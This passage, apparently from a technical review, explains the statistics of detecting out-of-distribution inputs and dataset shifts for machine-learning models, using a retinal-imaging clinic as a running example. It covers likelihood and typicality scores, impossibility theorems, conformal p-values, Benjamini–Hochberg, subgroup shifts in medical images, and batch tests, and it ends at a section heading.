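2. If P can produce x, then x is compatible with P, however rare it is. Rare inputs do occur, and any particular high-resolution photograph is extremely improbable.
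3. Whether x is more likely to be foreign depends on how often the foreign source produces inputs like it. Let π be the share of foreign inputs and q their density. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is foreign are

 π/(1 − π) × q(x)/p(x)

4. Nobody knows q in advance. A score ranks inputs from least to most suspicious, and the correct ranking depends on q, so choosing a score means assuming something about q.

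The likelihood score also depends on an assumption about q. It ranks inputs correctly if q is constant, because q(x)/p(x) is then higher wherever p(x) is lower.

An example from Li and colleagues shows how the assumption can make detection worse. Each input is a single number. Ordinary inputs have a normal distribution with mean 0 and foreign ones a normal distribution with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio q(x)/p(x) is exp(2x − 2), which rises with x, so the best possible score is x itself, with an AUROC of 0.92. The likelihood score, even with a perfect model of P, gives −3 and 3 the same value and reaches only 0.86. A model that wrongly puts the mean of the ordinary inputs far below zero would rank inputs by x and do better than the perfect model. But if the foreign mean is −2, using x as the score gives an AUROC of 0.08, while the likelihood score still gives 0.86.

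The second step is questionable. If P cannot produce x at all, a single input does refute P, and the referral letter is surely such a case. But a finite set of reference photographs doesn't show exactly where the density of P falls to zero, so somebody has to judge that a letter lies outside P and an unusually blurred retinal photograph lies inside it.

### Likely and typical inputs

"Unusual" might mean that x has a low density or that x doesn't resemble what P normally produces. In many dimensions, an input can be unusual in one sense but not the other. For example, if P produces 1,000 independent numbers, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density is highest at the origin. It is proportional to exp(−r²/2), where r is the distance from the origin. But r² is a sum of 1,000 squares that average 1 each, so r is usually close to √1,000, or 31.6. About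 95 percent of draws lie between 30.2 and 33.0 from the origin, and the chance of a draw within 25 of it is below one in 10²⁰.

The reason is that the volume available at distance r from the origin grows in proportion to r⁹⁹⁹, and that growth outweighs the falling density until r reaches about 31.6. The density at the origin is roughly 10²¹⁷ times the density at a typical draw, but there is almost no volume near the origin.

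A likelihood detector therefore ranks the origin as the least suspicious point of all, although no draw will ever land near it. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposes testing for typicality instead. Let H be the average of −log p(x) over ordinary inputs. The score is then

typicality score = |−log p(x) − H|

The typicality score flags inputs whose density is unusually high or unusually low, so it flags the origin. But both scores pass the point whose first coordinate is 31.6 and whose other 999 are zero, because it has about the same density as an ordinary draw. No ordinary draw would have a coordinate more than 31 standard deviations from its mean. According to *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020), nobody had yet successfully applied typicality to single inputs from general distributions.

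The idea attracted interest as a possible explanation for a puzzling result. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) describes a generative model trained on pictures of clothing that gives higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing. Models trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 do the same with photographs of house numbers, and on such pairs the likelihood score does worse than chance. According to the typicality explanation, house numbers, like the origin, have a high density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images but occupy so little space that they never turn up.

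Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject that explanation. They think it more likely that CIFAR-10's distribution can't produce a house number, and that the models are wrong about the density there. A very small error can make a model assign foreign images a higher probability than ordinary ones. Suppose P spreads its probability evenly over a million images, and the model moves 1 percent of that probability to 10,000 foreign images, divided evenly among them. Each foreign image then has a probability of one in a million, while each ordinary image has 0.99 in a million. The model would still generate ordinary images 99 percent of the time, and its average log-likelihood on them would be only 0.01 lower than a perfect model's.

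They also question whether the typical set deserves special treatment. Take 100 coin flips with a 75 percent chance of heads. A sequence of 100 heads isn't typical, but it is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. Replacing one of those sequences in the typical set with the all-heads sequence would keep the set the same size and raise its total probability. This is a fair objection to typicality as a general definition of "ordinary". An engineer who suspects a jammed sensor would still be right to flag 100 heads in a row, because a jammed sensor often produces exactly that.

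Others blame the foreign images' simplicity. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, split the average log-likelihood of foreign inputs into two terms:

average of log p_θ(x) under Q = −KL(Q, p_θ) − entropy(Q)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when the model fits Q badly, and entropy measures how varied Q is. If the foreign images are much alike, their low entropy can outweigh the bad fit and give them a higher average likelihood than the ordinary ones. Kirichenko and colleagues add that the kind of model they studied learns mainly how neighboring pixels relate, which is similar across many sorts of picture. These accounts are partly compatible, since the entropy formula describes which foreign sets will score well and estimation error explains why a model gives them any density.

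Another weakness of density as a measure of strangeness is that it depends on the units. If the brightness of a picture is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, no brightness is more suspicious than another. If we record the square of the brightness instead, the density at a brightness of 0.1 becomes nine times the density at 0.9, even though the pictures are the same. Li and colleagues note that the ratio q(x)/p(x) doesn't change under such conversions, because both densities change by the same factor.

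### What the impossibility results prove

Zhang and colleagues proved a theorem about the dependence on q. It applies to any score, even one that uses exact knowledge of P, as long as there is a positive probability that the score takes a value shared by more than one input. For any such score, there is a distribution Q, different from P, on which the score does no better than guessing, meaning that its power equals its false-alarm rate at every threshold.

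The proof constructs Q by moving probability between inputs that have the same score. The distribution of scores doesn't change, so no threshold on the score can separate Q from P. In one of the paper's examples, P produces pairs of independent standard normal numbers. Q produces pairs the same way, but flips the sign of the second number whenever the two signs differ. The flip doesn't change a pair's density under P, so neither likelihood nor typicality can detect it.

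A score designed for this Q would do better. It could flag every pair with matching signs, which would catch all foreign pairs but also half of the ordinary ones, for an AUROC of 0.75. No score can exceed that, because P produces matching pairs too. A batch of twenty foreign pairs is easier to detect, because all twenty have matching signs, and twenty pairs from P would all match only about once in a million times.

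Under this theorem, some Q defeats each score, but not necessarily the same Q for every score. Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers should state which foreign distributions they have in mind before comparing detectors. Jaziri and colleagues extend the result to show that two different foreign distributions can produce identical scores. A single score may therefore not distinguish a corrupted picture that the clinic should discard from a new kind of picture that it should learn to handle.

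Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether more data could help. Their learner receives n labeled ordinary inputs and no foreign ones. From a fixed family, it has to choose a rule that classifies ordinary inputs and flags foreign ones. They call the problem learnable if one algorithm approaches the best rule in the family as n grows, at a rate that holds for every permitted pair of ordinary and foreign distributions.

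If every pair of distributions is permitted, the problem isn't learnable for any family of rules that differ at all in what they flag. One cause is that ordinary and foreign inputs can overlap. A rule that accepts everything makes no errors when all inputs are ordinary, and neither does a rule that flags everything when all are foreign. But when both kinds occur and overlap, every rule makes some errors. In the earlier example with means of 0 and 2, and equal numbers of each kind, the best rule is wrong 16 percent of the time. The best rule also depends on the share of foreign inputs, which can't be estimated from the training data.

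Forbidding overlap doesn't rescue the learner in general. Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility theorem for ordinary and foreign distributions that never produce the same input. It assumes that:

- for every possible input, some rule in the family would flag it;
- the family has a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a set of rules is;
- there is no upper limit on how many different inputs a rule in the family can accept.

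A finite VC dimension normally makes ordinary classification learnable, so the result was discouraging. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), an extended version by Fang, Li and colleagues, proves similar theorems for learners judged by AUROC.

Both papers also give conditions under which detection is learnable. For fully connected neural networks and distributions that don't overlap, it is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a color image of 32 by 32 pixels can take about 10⁷³⁹⁸ forms, so the theorem is of little practical use. A more useful result is that detection is learnable when out-of-distribution images differ clearly from in-distribution ones in both content and style. The papers advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

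Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that the definition is too strict. It requires a number of training inputs, fixed in advance, that is sufficient for every permitted distribution. They also consider non-uniform learnability, where the amount of data needed can vary with the distribution and can't be known beforehand. Even then, the absence of overlap between ordinary and foreign inputs is not enough, which disproves a conjecture of Fang and colleagues. But detection becomes learnable if every foreign input is more than some known distance τ from every ordinary one. The learner can accept any input within τ of a reference input and flag the rest. It never misses a foreign input, and its false-alarm rate approaches zero as the reference data cover the ordinary region more densely. Detection is also learnable if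 there is no overlap and either the ordinary or the foreign inputs have a density that changes smoothly.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work on standard benchmarks because those benchmarks have such favorable properties. That seems right, so a good benchmark result is evidence for a detector only when foreign inputs are separated from ordinary ones in a similar way. The clinic can reasonably assume a wide gap between retinas and letters, at least in the features of a suitable network, but it has less reason to assume such a gap between a known eye disease and a new one.

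### Conformal p-values

None of this prevents the clinic from controlling false alarms, which depend only on ordinary inputs. A conformal p-value does so for any score. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study it in detail. The clinic sets aside n reference inputs that played no part in building the score, and calculates

p(x) = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high as the score of x) / (n + 1)

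If 999 reference photographs have been scored and four of them score at least as high as a new one, the new photograph's p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. The permutation test's guarantee applies here with a batch of one. If x is ordinary, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, so the probability of a p-value at or below t is at most t. As with the batch tests, this doesn't guarantee power, because random scores would also meet this bound without helping to detect out-of-distribution inputs.

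With n reference inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a clinic that wants to flag inputs at a threshold of 0.001 needs at least 999 reference inputs. With 500, the smallest p-value is about 0.002, and the detector could never flag an input, however unusual.

The probability in the guarantee covers the random choice of the reference set as well as the new input. Most clinics use one reference set for a long time, and theirs may be unlucky. If it happens to contain few high scores, too many ordinary inputs will look extreme, month after month. Bates and colleagues describe the spread exactly for scores without ties. With ℓ as the whole-number part of (n + 1)t, the long-run false-alarm rate at threshold t has the distribution

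Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ)

With 999 reference inputs and a threshold of 0.01, the false-alarm rate averages 1 percent over all possible reference sets, but the rate for a particular set may well be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.7 percent. At a threshold of 0.001, the cutoff is the highest reference score, and about 14 percent of reference sets give a false-alarm rate more than twice the intended 0.1 percent.

Bates and colleagues offer a stricter alternative, the calibration-conditional p-value. The user chooses a small probability δ, and with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the reference set, the false-alarm rate stays at or below t for every threshold t at once. The method raises the p-values to achieve this, so it misses some detections. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, one version raises the smallest p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046, and a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. Under that version,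 a threshold of 0.001 requires about 4,600 reference inputs instead of 999.

Both versions guarantee the false-alarm rate only while the reference data represent the clinic's ordinary patients. If ordinary photographs change, the rate can change too.

### When foreign inputs are rare

Suppose a service receives a million inputs, of which 100 are foreign. Its detector catches 80 percent of foreign inputs and has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. (If scores were normally distributed, this would take an AUROC of about 0.99.)

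| | Inputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign | 100 | 80 |
| Ordinary | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,079 |

Only 80 of about 10,080 flags are correct. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each flag would need 84 hours to check them all. The p-values are valid, and every flagged input has a p-value of 0.01 or less, yet more than 99 percent of the flagged inputs are ordinary. To make half of the flags correct while still catching 80 foreign inputs, the service would have to reduce its false-alarm rate to 0.008 percent, and conformal p-values that small require about 12,500 reference inputs.

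A service like this may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged inputs that are in fact ordinary. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this for a set of m inputs and a chosen rate α:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, p₍₁₎ to p₍ₘ₎.
2. Find the largest k for which p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kα/m.
3. Flag the k inputs with the smallest p-values. If there is no such k, flag nothing.

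A threshold t flags at most about mt ordinary inputs. If it flags k inputs in total, the share of false flags is at most about mt/k. The procedure picks the largest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below α. With ten inputs and α = 0.1, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on. If the smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.008 and 0.025 and the others are all above 0.1, the procedure flags three inputs. A Bonferroni correction, with a limit of 0.01 for every input, would flag two.

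Conformal p-values pose a technical problem because they all use the same reference set and so aren't independent. Bates and colleagues prove that they depend on each other in a way that does no harm to this procedure. The false discovery rate is at most α times the share of ordinary inputs, again on average over reference sets. (Combining the p-values into one verdict on the whole batch is a different task, and there the dependence can do harm.)

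The number of reference inputs limits what the procedure can detect. Suppose the service has 10,000 reference inputs and sets α at 0.1. The smallest possible p-value is then about 0.0001, and the procedure flags nothing unless at least 1,000 of the million inputs have that value. Even if all 100 foreign inputs had it, along with about 100 ordinary ones, the procedure would flag none of them. To flag 80 or 90 inputs at the same α, the service would need more than 100,000 reference inputs. It would also have to wait for the whole set of inputs, since whether each one is flagged depends on the p-values of the others.

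### Recent evidence on scores from classifiers

In the extended version of a 2025 position paper, Li and colleagues claim that scores from supervised classifiers measure the wrong thing. Logit-based scores measure whether the model is unsure which of its classes to choose, and feature-based scores measure whether an input's features are far from those of the training data. An ordinary input can be ambiguous, and an out-of-distribution input can be easy to assign to a class.

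Experiments by Li and colleagues support both halves of the argument. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and models are less certain about them. Logit-based scores reached an AUROC of only about 0.6 when separating these photographs from out-of-distribution ones. In another experiment, they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the features that distinguish dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537.

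To find out how much a better score could achieve, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the features of ordinary and foreign images together, which no real detector could do. Even this classifier made mistakes on difficult collections. With the largest network they tried, pre-trained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was still below 0.95. They call this error irreducible, but it is strictly a limit of linear classifiers, and a more flexible classifier might do better. The gap between the best existing score and the linear classifier was also large. Much of it disappeared when they restricted the Mahalanobis score to the features most useful for detecting a particular foreign collection, but using those features made detection of other collections worse.

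The usual remedies have similar limits. Outlier exposure trains a classifier to be uncertain on a collection of foreign examples. In tests, it improved detection of most new classes but cut accuracy by over 10 percent on altered images of the known classes, which a model should handle. Adding an "anything else" class worked only for foreign inputs similar to those used in training. A network trained with keyboards and porcupines as its known classes and cups and skyscrapers as "anything else" recognized bottles and cans as foreign but failed on hamsters and mice.

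Li and colleagues call the whole approach "fundamentally flawed", which is stronger than the evidence requires, since they accept that existing scores sometimes get reasonable benchmark results. They do establish that these scores succeed when out-of-distribution inputs also happen to make the classifier uncertain or lie far from the training data, and that nothing in a classifier's training ensures that they will.

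*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 40 detection methods in 3,795 configurations on seven benchmarks, taken from skin photographs, chest X-rays and pictures of industrial products. Most of the methods were worse at detecting marks whose color differed from that of the region the network had learned to examine. In one benchmark, a network classified skin lesions as malignant or benign after training on images without ink, and the out-of-distribution images had ink marks on the skin. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5 percent higher for red ink than for black, although red ink looks more like a lesion and would be expected to be harder to detect.

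The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white often missed a person in a black gorilla suit. Some skin photographs include color charts. Anthony and colleagues recolored the reddish charts black and the others the color of a lesion, then tested the detectors on the altered pictures to rule out some other difference between the images.

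They use the Mahalanobis formula to explain why the feature-based methods had larger drops than methods based on the classifier's confidence. The color of a mark mostly affects features that already vary a great deal among ordinary images. The formula divides by that variance, so even a large change in these features adds little to the distance. The study is limited because it excluded large pre-trained models, which might have been trained on the public test images, and because two of its benchmarks contain fewer than 20 foreign images each.

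Removing the color-sensitive features reduced the effect for several methods. But Anthony and colleagues identified those features using out-of-distribution images with marks of both kinds, and a clinic that had never seen ink on a photograph would have no such images.

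## Shifts made up entirely of ordinary inputs

A subgroup shift contains no foreign inputs, so even a perfect per-input detector would find nothing to flag. The argument has three steps.

1. Every input in the batch is of a kind that is common in the reference data.
2. A per-input detector flags only inputs that are rare in the reference data.
3. It therefore flags few of the batch's inputs or none, however much the mixture has changed.

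The older-camera pictures fit this description. They make up a tenth of the reference data, so a detector that flagged all of them would have a false-alarm rate of at least 10 percent.

The argument depends on the word "common" in its first step, and it weakens as the subgroup gets rarer. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument for medical images, but describes a subgroup shift more broadly as one within the support of the original distribution, meaning that every input in the batch could also have come from P. That description would include a batch made up of the blurriest thousandth of the reference photographs, and a detector might well flag those.

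### A batch of identical copies

Suppose a fault in the clinic's upload software sends one sharp, typical photograph 100 times. The detector's verdict depends only on the image itself, so every copy gets the same score. If that score is in the middle of the reference scores, each copy gets a conformal p-value of about 0.5 and passes. Anyone who opened the folder would see the repeated photograph and know that something was wrong.

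A batch test detects the fault easily. For any one of the model's outputs, the batch's cumulative curve jumps from 0 to 1 at a single value. Wherever the jump is, the reference curve is at least 0.5 away from either its top or its bottom, so the KS statistic D is at least 0.5. In a batch of 100, a D of about 0.16 is enough for an alarm. (The clinic could also search for duplicate files, but that too means comparing inputs with one another.)

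*Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection*, a 2019 survey, gives a more realistic example from credit-card fraud. A card's log contains a restaurant bill of $1,127.80, which is suspicious by itself, and a run of purchases of exactly $75 at a single shop, which is suspicious even though one such purchase would hardly attract attention. *One-Class Support Measure Machines for Group Anomaly Detection* (2014) describes a similar problem in particle physics, where collision events may be anomalous only as a group.

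### Could the number of flags reveal the shift?

A critic might reply that the detector doesn't have to recognize any particular older-camera picture. If softer pictures score slightly higher on average, more of them will cross the threshold and the number of flags each month will rise.

This can happen, within limits. Let s be the subgroup's share of the reference data and α the detector's overall false-alarm rate. Flags on the subgroup are only part of all the flags on reference data, so

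flag rate within the subgroup ≤ α/s

With α at 1 percent and s at 10 percent, the detector can flag at most 10 percent of the older camera's pictures, whatever score the clinic uses. In the month when 1,600 of the 2,000 pictures come from that camera, the expected number of flags is about 4 if the detector never flags the older camera and 160 if it flags nothing else. If it treats both cameras alike, the expected number is 20, as in any other month. An operator can therefore detect the shift from the count only if the score responds to the subgroup, and relying on the count is already a batch test.

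### The experiment with handwritten fives

Koch and colleagues tested ODIN, a per-input detector that refines the maximum softmax score. ODIN divides the logits by a constant before applying the softmax function and slightly alters each image to make the classifier more confident. They chose ODIN because it was widely used and had performed best in a recent comparison of confidence-based detectors.

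ODIN was run twice, each time on a batch of handwritten 5s from MNIST. In one run, the reference data contained no 5s, and the classifier was trained on the other nine digits. The other run kept all ten digits. Each classifier was 98 percent accurate on the digits it was trained on, and the threshold in each run accepted 95 percent of the reference images.

| Reference data | Batch | AUROC | Share of 5s flagged |
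|---|---|---|---|
| All digits except 5 | Only 5s | 0.96 | 80 percent |
| All ten digits | Only 5s | 0.44 | 4 percent |

The 5s were the same in both runs, but ODIN flagged most of them when 5 was a new kind of input and let 96 percent through when 5 was one of ten familiar digits. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the 5s looked, if anything, slightly more ordinary than digits in general. Koch and colleagues report that they found the same pattern with other detectors and other shifts.

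Counting flags would not have revealed the shift. About 9 percent of MNIST images are 5s, so under the formula, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent could flag up to 55 percent of them. ODIN flagged 4 percent, less than its rate on the ordinary mixture. In a batch of 1,000 such images, an operator would expect 50 flags and get about 40, but the count ordinarily varies by about 7 from batch to batch.

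Handwritten digits are a favorable case for the argument, though, because the 5s were easy for the classifier. A subgroup that is difficult for it to classify should lower its confidence and produce more flags.

In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) changed the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients and ran KS tests on the outputs of a pneumonia detection model. The tests detected less than 5 percent of these shifts, about the false alarm rate of a test at the 5 percent level. In batches of 250 mammography exams, KS tests on a model's outputs detected 25 percent of changes in the mix of scanners, while tests on features from trained networks detected at least 80 percent.

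If a KS test finds almost no difference in an output, the share of inputs beyond any threshold on that output has probably not changed much either, so a softmax-based detector would have flagged about the same share as before. This doesn't apply to scores computed from features, such as the Mahalanobis score. However, tests on the outputs did better than tests on the features when Roschewitz and colleagues changed how many patients had the disease.

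### How much accuracy depends on the mixture

A subgroup shift can lower a model's accuracy without changing how the model treats any input. If the inputs within each group stay the same,

accuracy on the batch = Σ (group's share of the batch × accuracy within the group)

The validation figure is the same sum, but it uses each group's share of the validation data instead of its share of the batch. The loss therefore depends on how much accuracy differs between groups.

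*Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2023) measured such differences in two collections of medical images. One of them, Camelyon17, contains images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, which prepare and stain the tissue differently. A model trained on the mixture detected tumors with 86 percent accuracy overall, but 93 percent at one hospital and 76 percent at the hospital where it did worst. If only that last hospital used the model, accuracy would be ten points below the validated figure, even though the validation data included thousands of images from that hospital.

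The other collection consisted of 130,576 retinal photographs. The model's accuracy at grading diabetic retinopathy ranged from 81 percent for Indian patients to 90 percent for white patients.

In their 2024 journal version, Koch and colleagues also report sensitivity, the share of cases serious enough for referral that the model recognizes from photographs. It ranged from 50 percent for Native American patients, a figure based on only 261 photographs, to 79 percent for Indian patients, whose photographs the model graded least accurately. The model also graded photographs of patients with other eye diseases less accurately than other patients' (84 percent against 87) but recognized more of the cases that needed referral (82 percent against 58). Whether a shift toward one of these groups counts as harmful therefore depends on the measure. The researchers add that this model was not suitable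 for clinical use, so the figures show how large the gaps can be, not how any product performs.

Hospitals can record ethnicity and other diagnoses, but other groups may go unlabeled. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) looked for such groups in a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays, using a model that detects enlarged hearts. They sorted the 22,281 test images into 15 clusters, based on the model's predictions and on features from a general-purpose network trained on pictures and text. The model's accuracy ranged from 61 to 92 percent across these clusters, compared with 80 to 94 percent across groups defined by recorded attributes such as age, race and the direction of the X-ray beam.

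The range is wider partly because of the method, since clustering by prediction groups images that the model calls positive. In the cluster with the lowest accuracy, the model called almost every image positive, so its accuracy was close to the share of true cases, 61 percent. But the method doesn't explain why the model found 39 percent of the enlarged hearts in one cluster and 15 percent in another with similar recorded attributes. The researchers could not identify the cause, although the collection has more than 80 annotated attributes.

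*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, an earlier paper on the same method by Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, reports a cluster of 738 skin photographs on which a classifier was right 5 percent of the time. Only 17 showed malignant lesions, so the classifier must have labeled at least 680 benign lesions as malignant. If patients like these became more common at a clinic, counting patients by age or sex might not reveal the change.

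### How well batch tests detect subgroup shifts

In a 2023 study, Koch and colleagues compared three batch tests: a domain classifier, KS tests on the model's outputs, and a deep-kernel test, which is an MMD test with a kernel that a neural network learns from data. On Camelyon17, they used all five hospitals as reference data and took each batch from a single hospital. The domain classifier detected these shifts very reliably, and the deep-kernel test did well with batches of about 50 images or more.

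The retinal photographs were used to simulate a shift to lower image quality. The reference data included photographs of adequate, good and excellent quality, and the batch included only adequate ones. The domain-classifier test had a power of 0.16 with 10 images, 0.73 with 30, 0.86 with 50 and 1.00 with 100. With 100 images, the deep-kernel test had a power of only 0.22 and the KS tests 0.24.

The 2024 version repeated these experiments but limited the domain classifier to 1,000 training images. The table gives its power in both studies.

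| Batch contains only | Training images | 10 inputs | 30 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate quality | Full set (2023) | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Adequate quality | 1,000 (2024) | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Patients with other eye diseases | Full set (2023) | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Patients with other eye diseases | 1,000 (2024) | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
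| Women | Full set (2023) | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,000 (2024) | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Shifts in patient sex were much harder to detect. Human experts can't tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, and with 1,000 training images the domain classifier did no better than chance at any batch size. If the clinic recorded sex, it could detect the shift by counting the women in each batch. About 60 percent of the photographs in the collection came from women. If the same is true of patients, ten in a row will all be women only 0.6 percent of the time, so a batch of ten women would be enough to raise an alarm.

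In all these experiments, the subgroup made up the entire batch. A real shift may be milder, like the clinic's month when 80 percent of the pictures came from the older camera. Koch and colleagues also tried drawing low-quality photographs at five times their usual rate. If "low-quality" meant the photographs rated adequate, their share would rise from 40 to about 77 percent. In the 2023 study, the domain classifier still detected that shift reliably, while the other two tests lost more of their power.

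The subgroup's share of the reference data also matters. When a batch comes entirely from a group with share s, the probability of an input from outside the group falls from 1 − s to zero, and no other event's probability changes by more than that. Latin American patients supplied 69 percent of the retinal training photographs, so the largest change in any event's probability was 0.31. For Asian patients, who supplied 6 percent, it was 0.94.

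The 2024 results broadly follow this pattern. In batches of 500, the domain classifier needed at most 500 training images to detect every shift to white, African-descent or Asian patients. It needed 2,000 to detect nearly all shifts to Latin American patients, which the other two tests failed to detect.

Koch and colleagues suggest that shifts toward rare groups are easier to detect because they resemble out-of-distribution shifts. For comparison, they tested a batch of photographs whose quality was too poor to grade, which the reference data did not include. The domain classifier detected that shift every time with 100 training images and a batch of about 50. A per-input detector also has its best chance with a rare subgroup, since the limit α/s is higher when s is small.

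### The images a domain classifier has to learn from

The batch sizes in the table don't include the deployment images needed to train the domain classifier. In the 2023 study, the training data included 31,621 adequate-quality photographs. The clinic takes 2,000 photographs a month, so it would need almost sixteen months to collect that many. Cutting the training set to a tenth lowered the power with batches of 100 images from 1.00 to 0.95, and cutting it to a hundredth lowered the power to 0.72. The 2024 figure of 0.81, with 1,000 training images, falls between these two.

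A test that appears to need 100 images therefore needs 1,100 deployment images, or about seventeen days of the clinic's work. The domain classifier needed 30,000 training images to detect the change in patient sex with a power of 0.79, even in batches of 500. Collecting that many would take the clinic fifteen months. These images do not need diagnostic labels, and Koch and colleagues expect manufacturers to have enough of them in many settings.

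That may be true of a lasting change, such as a new screening district, but a shift that ends within a month would be over before the clinic had enough training images. The images also have to come from the shifted distribution, because a classifier trained on last spring's photographs has learned the differences that were present then. Roschewitz and colleagues point out that every new batch requires a new domain classifier, which they call "highly impractical in continuous monitoring scenarios".

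KS tests on the model's outputs avoid this drawback, but they had a power of only 0.24 in a case where the domain classifier had a power of 1.00. Roschewitz and colleagues propose training a network, without labels, on the same type of images as the monitored model receives, and then running an MMD test on its features. The network doesn't need retraining for each new batch. They combine this test with the KS tests, applying a Bonferroni correction across all the p-values, to detect changes in both the images and how common a disease is.

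*LOTTERY* (Tian, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where the batch is too small to split into training and test parts, even if the operator has plenty of reference data. The method learns several per-input scores from the reference data alone, including the Mahalanobis score and the average distance to the nearest reference inputs. For each score, it calculates how many standard deviations the batch average lies from the reference average, then sums the squares of these differences. A permutation test with held-out reference inputs then gives an exact guarantee on false alarms.

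The drawback is that the method is not tuned to the particular shift it has to detect. A score with the same average for older-camera pictures as for the rest adds nothing to the test's power, so Tian and colleagues combine scores that respond to different kinds of change.

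## A few unusual inputs inside a large ordinary batch

A batch can also shift in the opposite way, with nearly all of its inputs ordinary and a few of them foreign. Suppose that ten of the clinic's next 10,000 uploads are referral letters. If e is the share of foreign inputs and R is the distribution they come from, the batch comes from the mixture

Q = (1 − e)P + eR

Here e is 0.001. Q differs from P, so an alarm from a batch test would be correct, but most of the batch tests described so far would usually miss the letters. A per-input detector with a good score would find most of them.

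### Why averages miss rare inputs

Suppose that a detector's scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on ordinary photographs, and that letters score d higher on average. The mean score under Q is then

(1 − e) × 0 + e × d = ed

The ordinary inputs dilute the effect from d to ed. The average of n scores typically varies by 1/√n, so the shift amounts to ed√n standard errors. For a power of 80 percent, a one-sided test with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent needs a shift of about 2.49 standard errors, which gives

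n ≈ (2.49 / ed)²

If the share of foreign inputs falls to a tenth of its previous value, the test needs a hundred times as many inputs. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, derive the same formula for detecting whether a language model saw some of a benchmark's questions during training. There, e is the share of questions the model has seen.

If the letters score an average of 5 standard deviations higher than photographs, and both kinds of score are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the average of a batch of 10,000 rises by 0.005. That is half a standard error, which gives the test a power of about 13 percent. To reach 80 percent power, the test would need about 247,000 inputs, including 247 letters.

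The clinic could instead flag every input that scores above 4. This catches 84 percent of letters, or about eight of the ten, and flags an average of only 0.3 of the 9,990 photographs per batch. The number of flags would also work well as a batch alarm, because three or more flags occur in about 0.4 percent of clean batches and in 99 percent of batches with ten letters.

Dilution weakens other batch tests too. In a KS test, the true gap between the cumulative curves of P and Q is e times the gap between those of P and R, so it is never more than e. Even with a very large reference set, a KS test on one number per input needs a D of about 0.0136 to detect a shift in a batch of 10,000, and ten letters can add at most 0.001, however strange they look. The MMD between P and Q is also e times the MMD between P and R. A domain classifier that recognized every letter would still have to guess about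 the photographs, so with equal sets it would be right 50.05 percent of the time. Dilution probably helps explain why KS tests in *Failing Loudly* detected far fewer shifts when only 10 percent of the images had changed.

The formula for n is unreliable for small batches. With e = 0.1 and d = 5, it gives a batch size of 25, but the actual power is 67 percent, partly because 7 percent of such batches contain no foreign input. Shihab and colleagues found larger errors in practice. They trained language models further on half of a text collection, used the formula to choose a batch size for 80 percent power, and ran the test on mixtures of seen and unseen texts. In all nine combinations of model and text that passed their checks, the power was below 80 percent, ranging from 1 to 74 percent. Choosing the batch size by simulating the actual test worked better. The power was 79 to 92 percent in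 eight of the combinations, but they found no adequate size for the ninth.

Whether another statistic could beat the average depends on d. Shihab and colleagues prove that no test with a false-alarm rate of τ can have a power above

τ + ½√((1 + e²ρ²)ⁿ − 1)

where ρ² is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of foreign scores is from that of ordinary ones. For the normal scores in the example, ρ² is exp(d²) − 1. If d were only 0.5, ρ would be 0.53, and no test at the 5 percent level could detect ten foreign inputs among 10,000 with a power above 7.7 percent. Averaging loses very little in that case. When d is 5, ρ is about 268,000 and the bound rules nothing out. Averaging then wastes most of the evidence, because it gives a score of 5 only five times the weight of a score of 1, although the odds that the input is foreign are 485 million times higher.

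### Tukey's higher criticism

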